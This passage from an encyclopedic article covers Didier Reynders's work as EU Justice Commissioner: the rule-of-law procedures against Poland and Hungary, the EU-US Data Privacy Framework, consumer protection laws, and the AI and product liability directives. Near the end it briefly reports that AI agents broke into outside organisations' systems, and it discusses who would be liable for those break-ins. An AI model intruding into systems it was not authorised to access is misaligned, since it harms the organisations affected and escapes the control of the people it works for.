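The Commission had opened a procedure against Poland in December 2017, two years before Reynders arrived, under Article 7 of the EU treaty. A country can ultimately lose its voting rights under this article, but only if the other governments first agree unanimously that it has seriously and persistently breached EU values. Hungary had promised to protect Poland, so the threat was never very convincing.

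Court cases had more effect. Poland's Law and Justice government had created a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. The Commission challenged it, and in October 2021 the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day until it suspended the system. Poland abolished the chamber the following year but kept parts of the system, and the court later halved the daily fine.

The case also showed the limits of Reynders's influence. In June 2022 the Commission approved Poland's recovery plan, worth about €35 billion, on condition that the country reform how it disciplines judges. Two vice-presidents, Frans Timmermans and Margrethe Vestager, voted against the plan, and Reynders reportedly put his own reservations in writing.

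Donald Tusk's pro-EU coalition took office in December 2023. Its justice minister, Adam Bodnar, presented a plan in February 2024 to restore the independence of the courts, and within days the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion. The Commission formally closed the Article 7 procedure on 29 May 2024. Reynders had worked on the case until the spring, but when it closed he was on leave to campaign for another job, and Jourová was running his portfolio.

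Tusk's government had promised to follow European court rulings and had joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. But its main court laws were not yet in force, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, could veto them. The Article 7 procedure that Parliament opened against Hungary in 2018 lasted much longer. MEPs were preparing to end it in September 2026, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026).

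### Accusations of bias and delay

The governments that Reynders criticised accused the Commission of punishing conservatives. Hungary's justice minister, Judit Varga, rejected the first annual report and complained that it relied on groups financed by the Hungarian-American philanthropist George Soros. The European Conservative's *EU Court Says Hungary Funds Were Unlawfully Released in 2023* (2026) presented the Advocate General's opinion as political pressure on Orbán shortly before an election.

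Reynders's standard reply was that the Commission examined all 27 countries by the same method and that governments could challenge its decisions in court. A fair amount of evidence supports him. The reports criticised Belgium too, including for public authorities that ignored final court rulings, and the judges upheld the conditionality regulation in full. The Advocate General's opinion also weighs against the charge of bias against Orbán, since she faulted the Commission for being too generous to him.

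Poland is a better example for the critics. The Commission released a very large sum to a friendly government based on a plan and some early steps, but had made Hungary pass legislation first. The Commission could reasonably answer that Tusk's government accepted the authority of the EU's court, which its predecessor had disputed. Even so, it was trusting the people in office, which is an awkward basis for decisions that are supposed to depend on institutions.

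Most MEPs complained instead that the Commission acted too slowly. The conditionality regulation took effect almost two years before the EU first suspended money under it. EU leaders had caused much of the delay in December 2020, when they agreed that the Commission would wait for the court's ruling on the regulation, in order to secure Hungarian and Polish consent to the EU budget. Parliament objected that the leaders had no power to delay the law and sued the Commission for inaction in 2021, but later dropped the case.

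Reynders defended the wait as a way of building cases that would survive in court, and said that the Commission could still act on breaches going back to January 2021. His argument about building cases held up well, but waiting also meant that the Commission sent its formal notice to Hungary only after the April 2022 election, which Orbán won easily.

### Data transfers to the United States

The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the EU. The simplest way to lift this restriction is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission rules that a foreign country protects data well enough for companies to send it there freely. The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though it need not be identical.

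Reynders inherited a US arrangement called Privacy Shield. The Court of Justice had struck down its predecessor, Safe Harbor, in 2015 after a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. In July 2020, in a second case involving Schrems, it struck down Privacy Shield as well. The judges gave two main reasons:

1. US law let intelligence agencies collect Europeans' data without limiting them to what was strictly necessary.
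2. Europeans had no effective legal remedy. They could complain to an ombudsperson in the State Department, but that official was not independent enough and could not give the agencies binding orders.

Companies could still use standard contract clauses approved by the Commission, but they had to check whether US surveillance undermined the protection. Reynders's department issued new clauses in 2021 while he negotiated a replacement for Privacy Shield with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

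President Joe Biden signed the main American concession, Executive Order 14086, in October 2022. It required agencies to collect intelligence only for listed purposes and only as far as necessary and proportionate. It also set up a complaints system. A European first complains through a national data protection authority, and an official in the US intelligence services investigates. The complainant can then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and can order an agency to delete data. People do not have to prove that anyone spied on them, which would usually be impossible. But they never learn whether anyone did, because the reply says only that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy.

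The Commission adopted the adequacy decision, known as the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. The Commission reasoned that the limits on collection resolved the first objection of 2020 and the review court resolved the second. The decision covers only American companies that sign up to a set of privacy principles, which US regulators enforce. The new limits on surveillance also protect data sent under other arrangements, such as contract clauses.

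Critics thought the changes were weaker than they looked. The review "court" belongs to the executive branch, and the attorney general created it by regulation. A president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress. Agencies can still collect data in bulk, and the US government interprets "proportionate" under American law. In a non-binding resolution of May 2023, the European Parliament concluded that the framework did not provide essentially equivalent protection. Reynders considered the framework robust and was ready to defend it in court.

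Philippe Latombe, a French MP, brought the first challenge. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found that the review court had sufficient guarantees of independence, in part because the attorney general can dismiss its judges only for cause. It also held that bulk collection does not need a judge's prior approval as long as judges can review it afterwards, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* explains.

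That judgment offers limited reassurance because the General Court assessed the framework as it stood in July 2023. In January 2025, President Donald Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog that the Commission had cited among the safeguards. This left the board with too few members to function normally. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

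Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, and the case appears to be still pending. Theodore Christakis, a law professor quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, expects the judges to declare it inadmissible without ruling on the substance, because the framework affects Latombe no differently from millions of other internet users. Schrems could still challenge the framework by complaining to a national authority, the route that brought down both earlier arrangements. Companies can keep using the framework in the meantime.

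Reynders also tried to fix a weakness in the GDPR. When a complaint concerns a company based in another member state, that country's regulator normally leads the investigation. Critics had singled out Ireland, where several American technology firms have their European headquarters, for delays. In July 2023 the Commission proposed common procedures and better cooperation between regulators. The EU adopted the law in late 2025, a year after Reynders left the Commission.

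### Competition, the Council of Europe and the end of the term

In September 2023 Vestager, the competition commissioner, took leave to seek the presidency of the European Investment Bank, and von der Leyen added her portfolio to Reynders's. He held it for about three months. On 25 September the Commission blocked Booking from buying the Swedish flight-booking firm eTraveli for about €1.6 billion. Booking already dominated online hotel reservations in Europe, and the Commission expected that people who bought flights from eTraveli would then book hotels with the same group. Vestager's staff had done most of the investigation before Reynders took over.

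In January 2024 Belgium again put Reynders forward for secretary general of the Council of Europe, the post he had failed to win in 2019. He took leave from the Commission in mid-April to campaign. On 25 June the organisation's assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, elected Alain Berset, a former Swiss president, with 114 votes. Indrek Saar of Estonia received 85, and Reynders came third with 46.

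He returned to the Commission for its last five months and presented his final rule-of-law report in July. It included chapters on Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia, which hoped to join the EU. Reynders was interested in a second term, but on 2 September Belgium nominated Hadja Lahbib, the foreign minister, who was from his own party. Von der Leyen had asked governments for more female candidates. Lahbib became commissioner for crisis management and equality, and Michael McGrath of Ireland took over justice on 1 December 2024.

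## Commissioner for Justice: consumer protection and liability for AI

Reynders's portfolio also included consumer protection. In November 2020 he presented the New Consumer Agenda, a five-year programme that dealt mostly with online shopping, product safety and the environmental impact of consumption.

### Lawsuits, recalls and repairs

That same month the EU adopted a directive on collective lawsuits. Jourová had proposed it in 2018, after the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which American car owners received compensation much sooner than most Europeans. Every member state must now let approved consumer bodies sue a company on behalf of many buyers. These bodies can ask the court for refunds, repairs or compensation, and for an order to stop the illegal practice.

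Consumers normally pay none of the legal costs. Each country decides whether consumers must sign up to a claim for compensation or are included unless they object, but people who live in another country must always sign up. The rules have applied since June 2023, although most governments missed the deadline for writing them into national law.

Reynders proposed the General Product Safety Regulation in 2021. The EU adopted it in 2023, and it has applied since 13 December 2024. Any company that sells consumer goods in the EU, including one that ships them from outside, must now have a business or representative in the EU that the authorities can hold responsible. Online marketplaces must take down a dangerous product within two working days of an official order.

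When a company recalls a product, it must contact every buyer it can identify and normally offer them a choice of at least two of repair, replacement and refund. It may not play down the danger by calling the recall "voluntary" or "precautionary".

A 2024 directive on repair, which countries had to apply from 31 July 2026, covers listed products such as washing machines, fridges and smartphones. Manufacturers must repair these on request, free or for a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee has run out. They may not use contract terms or software to block independent repairers without good reason. A buyer who chooses repair over replacement during the guarantee gets an extra year of cover. The weak point is the word "reasonable", because few customers will pay most of the price of a new machine for a repair.

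Reynders had less success when he relied on companies' goodwill. In 2023 he invited technology and advertising firms to agree on a voluntary "cookie pledge" to reduce pop-ups asking people to accept online tracking. Under the draft, websites would explain how they made their money, offer less intrusive advertising to people who refused tracking, and wait a year before asking them again. The companies did not commit, and the pledge never took effect. They had little reason to give up advertising income when they could carry on as before. In November 2025 the Commission proposed binding rules on cookies instead.

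His department also reviewed whether consumer law protected people enough online, and published the results in October 2024. On 11 November 2026, the Commission followed up by proposing a Digital Fairness Act. According to Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, it covers addictive design, unfair personalisation and "dark patterns", page designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make.

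### The company due diligence law

In April 2020, Reynders told MEPs that he would propose a law to make companies deal with human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. The proposal took almost two years, partly because the Commission's internal review board twice found the supporting analysis inadequate.

The EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024. It required large companies to identify, prevent and end serious harm, such as forced labour or pollution, in their own operations and among their suppliers. They also had to set up a complaints procedure and adopt a plan for reducing their effect on the climate. Several governments had objected to the cost, so the final version covered far fewer companies than the Commission had proposed.

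In February 2025, within months of Reynders's departure, the Commission proposed to weaken the directive as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The EU postponed the first deadlines that April and adopted the substantive changes in February 2026.

| | As adopted in 2024 | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
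| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Climate plan | Required | Dropped |
| Victims' right to sue | Common EU rules | Left to national law |

The largest companies still have the central duty to look for harm and act on it. Losing the common rules on lawsuits may matter more than the lower fines, because someone injured at a foreign supplier now depends on what a particular member state's law allows.

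### Two proposals on liability

Reynders's main work on AI concerned who pays when it causes harm. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. The first was a revised Product Liability Directive, to replace a 1985 law that made producers pay for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. The second, the AI Liability Directive, covered fault-based claims, in which the victim has to show that someone breached a duty of care. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, led on the first and Reynders on the second.

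The 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. The revised version, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly includes software, and therefore AI systems. It exempts free open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. Manufacturers can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to provide one needed for safety, as long as they control the product. Individuals can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property unless they use it solely for work. They can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data, but only if they never use it for work.

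The AI Liability Directive was broader in some ways. According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022), both companies and individuals could have claimed compensation from anyone whose fault had influenced the AI system, for any damage that national law recognised. EUbusiness gave the example of a job applicant who suffers discrimination in recruitment that uses AI. But the proposal did not cover cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that victims could trace the damage to a human act in the usual way.

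### An example: the delivery drone

Suppose a parcel company flies a delivery drone in stronger wind than the manufacturer's instructions allow. The drone swerves into a street and breaks a pedestrian's arm. She cannot tell whether the navigation software was faulty or the company should have kept the drone on the ground.

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, she could sue the manufacturer and the firm that wrote the navigation software. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, she could sue the importer. She would have to prove that the drone was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect.

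The defect is hard to prove without the drone's data. Once the pedestrian has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as flight logs and test results. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the drone did not meet a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of injury;
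- the drone obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

Even with the logs, the software might be too complex for her to prove her case. She would then only need to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely, and the court would presume it. The manufacturer could still rebut that presumption.

It might well succeed if the drone flew safely in the conditions it was built for. Her better claim would then be against the parcel company, but the Product Liability Directive does not normally cover a business that merely used the product. She would need to sue under national law for fault, and this is where the AI Liability Directive would have helped. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) set three conditions:

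1. She proves that the company broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of injury, here by ignoring the wind limit.
2. The court finds it reasonably likely that this breach influenced what the drone's AI system did.
3. She proves that the AI system's action, the swerve, caused her injury.

The court would then presume that flying in high wind had caused the swerve, the step she would find hardest to prove. The company could rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the same drone had swerved in the same way in calm air.

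If the drone's AI counted as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, she could also have asked the court to order the company to disclose records. The Commission's drone example assumed that the AI would be high-risk. If the company ignored the order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty that the records concerned. If the AI was not high-risk, she would have had no such right to records, and the court would have presumed the causal link only if proving it would have been excessively difficult for her.

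Some drone victims have a simpler option because national law already makes the drone's operator liable without fault, as German aviation law does. The proposal would have let countries keep such rules.

### Reynders's argument from trust

Reynders argued that people would not take up AI unless they felt protected from it. In a speech in early 2020, he called trust "the necessary precondition", according to Information Age's *How is the European Commission governing AI and trying to gain trust?* He warned that consumers might not be compensated for AI errors and promised to work on both EU and national liability rules. When the Commission published the two proposals, he again made this case, saying that drones and AI-run delivery services "can only work when consumers feel safe and protected", according to Euronews' *EU proposes rules to make it easier to sue makers of AI*.

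The argument is plausible, but the main figures in the proposal supported a somewhat different one, about companies' worries over legal risk rather than customers refusing to use AI. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, making it the most commonly cited external obstacle. The Commission also estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, largely because businesses would face less legal uncertainty.

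Concern for business also shaped the proposal. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability (liability without fault) for operators of high-risk AI. In the Commission's consultation, consumer groups and academics supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses considered it disproportionate. The Commission deferred the question to a review five years after the rules took effect.

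Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC thought this left people with less protection from AI services than from a lawnmower, whose maker pays for defects regardless of fault. Kahn (2022) reported in *The EU is crafting liability laws for A.I. products that cause injuries* that she said consumers would find the new rules practically impossible to use. The drone example partly supports her view. The pedestrian has a good case because the parcel company ignored a clear limit, but she would struggle if the company had followed every instruction.

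### The Product Liability Directive takes effect

Parliament and the Council adopted the Product Liability Directive in October 2024, shortly before Reynders left office. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products marketed on that day under neither the old law nor the new one, so the EU corrected it in May 2026. The 1985 rules will still govern older products.

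As of 4 December 2026, Austria's government had not yet sent parliament its bill to implement the directive, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Victims generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so a late national law can delay the benefit to them.

### The AI Liability Directive's withdrawal

The AI proposal moved much more slowly. Parliament suspended work on it until the EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the Commission sent an updated version that July. In September, a study by Parliament's research service recommended replacing the proposal with a regulation on liability for software in general, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

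By then many MEPs doubted that the EU needed another liability law. On 28 January 2025 Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, told the internal market committee that existing law covered every known case. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the file, defended the proposal but said he would consider dropping it if it added no value, as reported in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

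Two weeks later the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". By then Reynders had been out of office for more than two months. Voss blamed lobbying by large technology companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The industry welcomed the decision, but the January debate shows that the proposal was already in trouble.

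Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the withdrawal before Parliament's legal affairs committee on 9 April. She gave two main reasons (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). Member states would implement a directive differently, so it would not create uniform rules, and she preferred regulations. She also wanted the EU to apply the AI Act fully and simplify its existing digital laws before proposing more.

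Voss replied that a true single market needed liability rules anyway. He had already warned that companies would face 27 national legal systems and a "Wild West" that benefited only big technology firms (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). He also pointed out that the AI Act sets rules for how companies prevent harm, whereas liability rules apply only after AI has caused it.

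In the *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), published by the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, civil society groups asked for new liability rules that would not require victims to prove fault. They said the Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination and gives people no claim against a bank, insurer or public authority that uses another company's AI.

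Virkkunen was right that the directive would have left differences between countries, particularly since it let them keep rules more favourable to victims. But withdrawing it leaves at least as many, and the regulation that Parliament's researchers had suggested would have resolved her objection. The groups also identified real gaps, which Reynders's proposal would have only partly closed. It would not have covered someone refused a loan by a bank employee who had followed an AI system's advice. Victims can still sue under national law, and Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, thought the results did not usually differ much between countries.

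The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, but the debate resumed a year later after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen insisted that the AI Act was enough to deal with such risks, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The EU had by then delayed a core part of that law, which weakens the case for waiting to see how it works.

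In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

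The Product Liability Directive covers the break-ins poorly, because only individuals can claim under it and a manufacturer can escape liability if it has not yet marketed the product or put it into service. Reynders's proposal would have let a hacked company claim too, provided it could prove that the developer was at fault. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission has stood by its withdrawal of the proposal.
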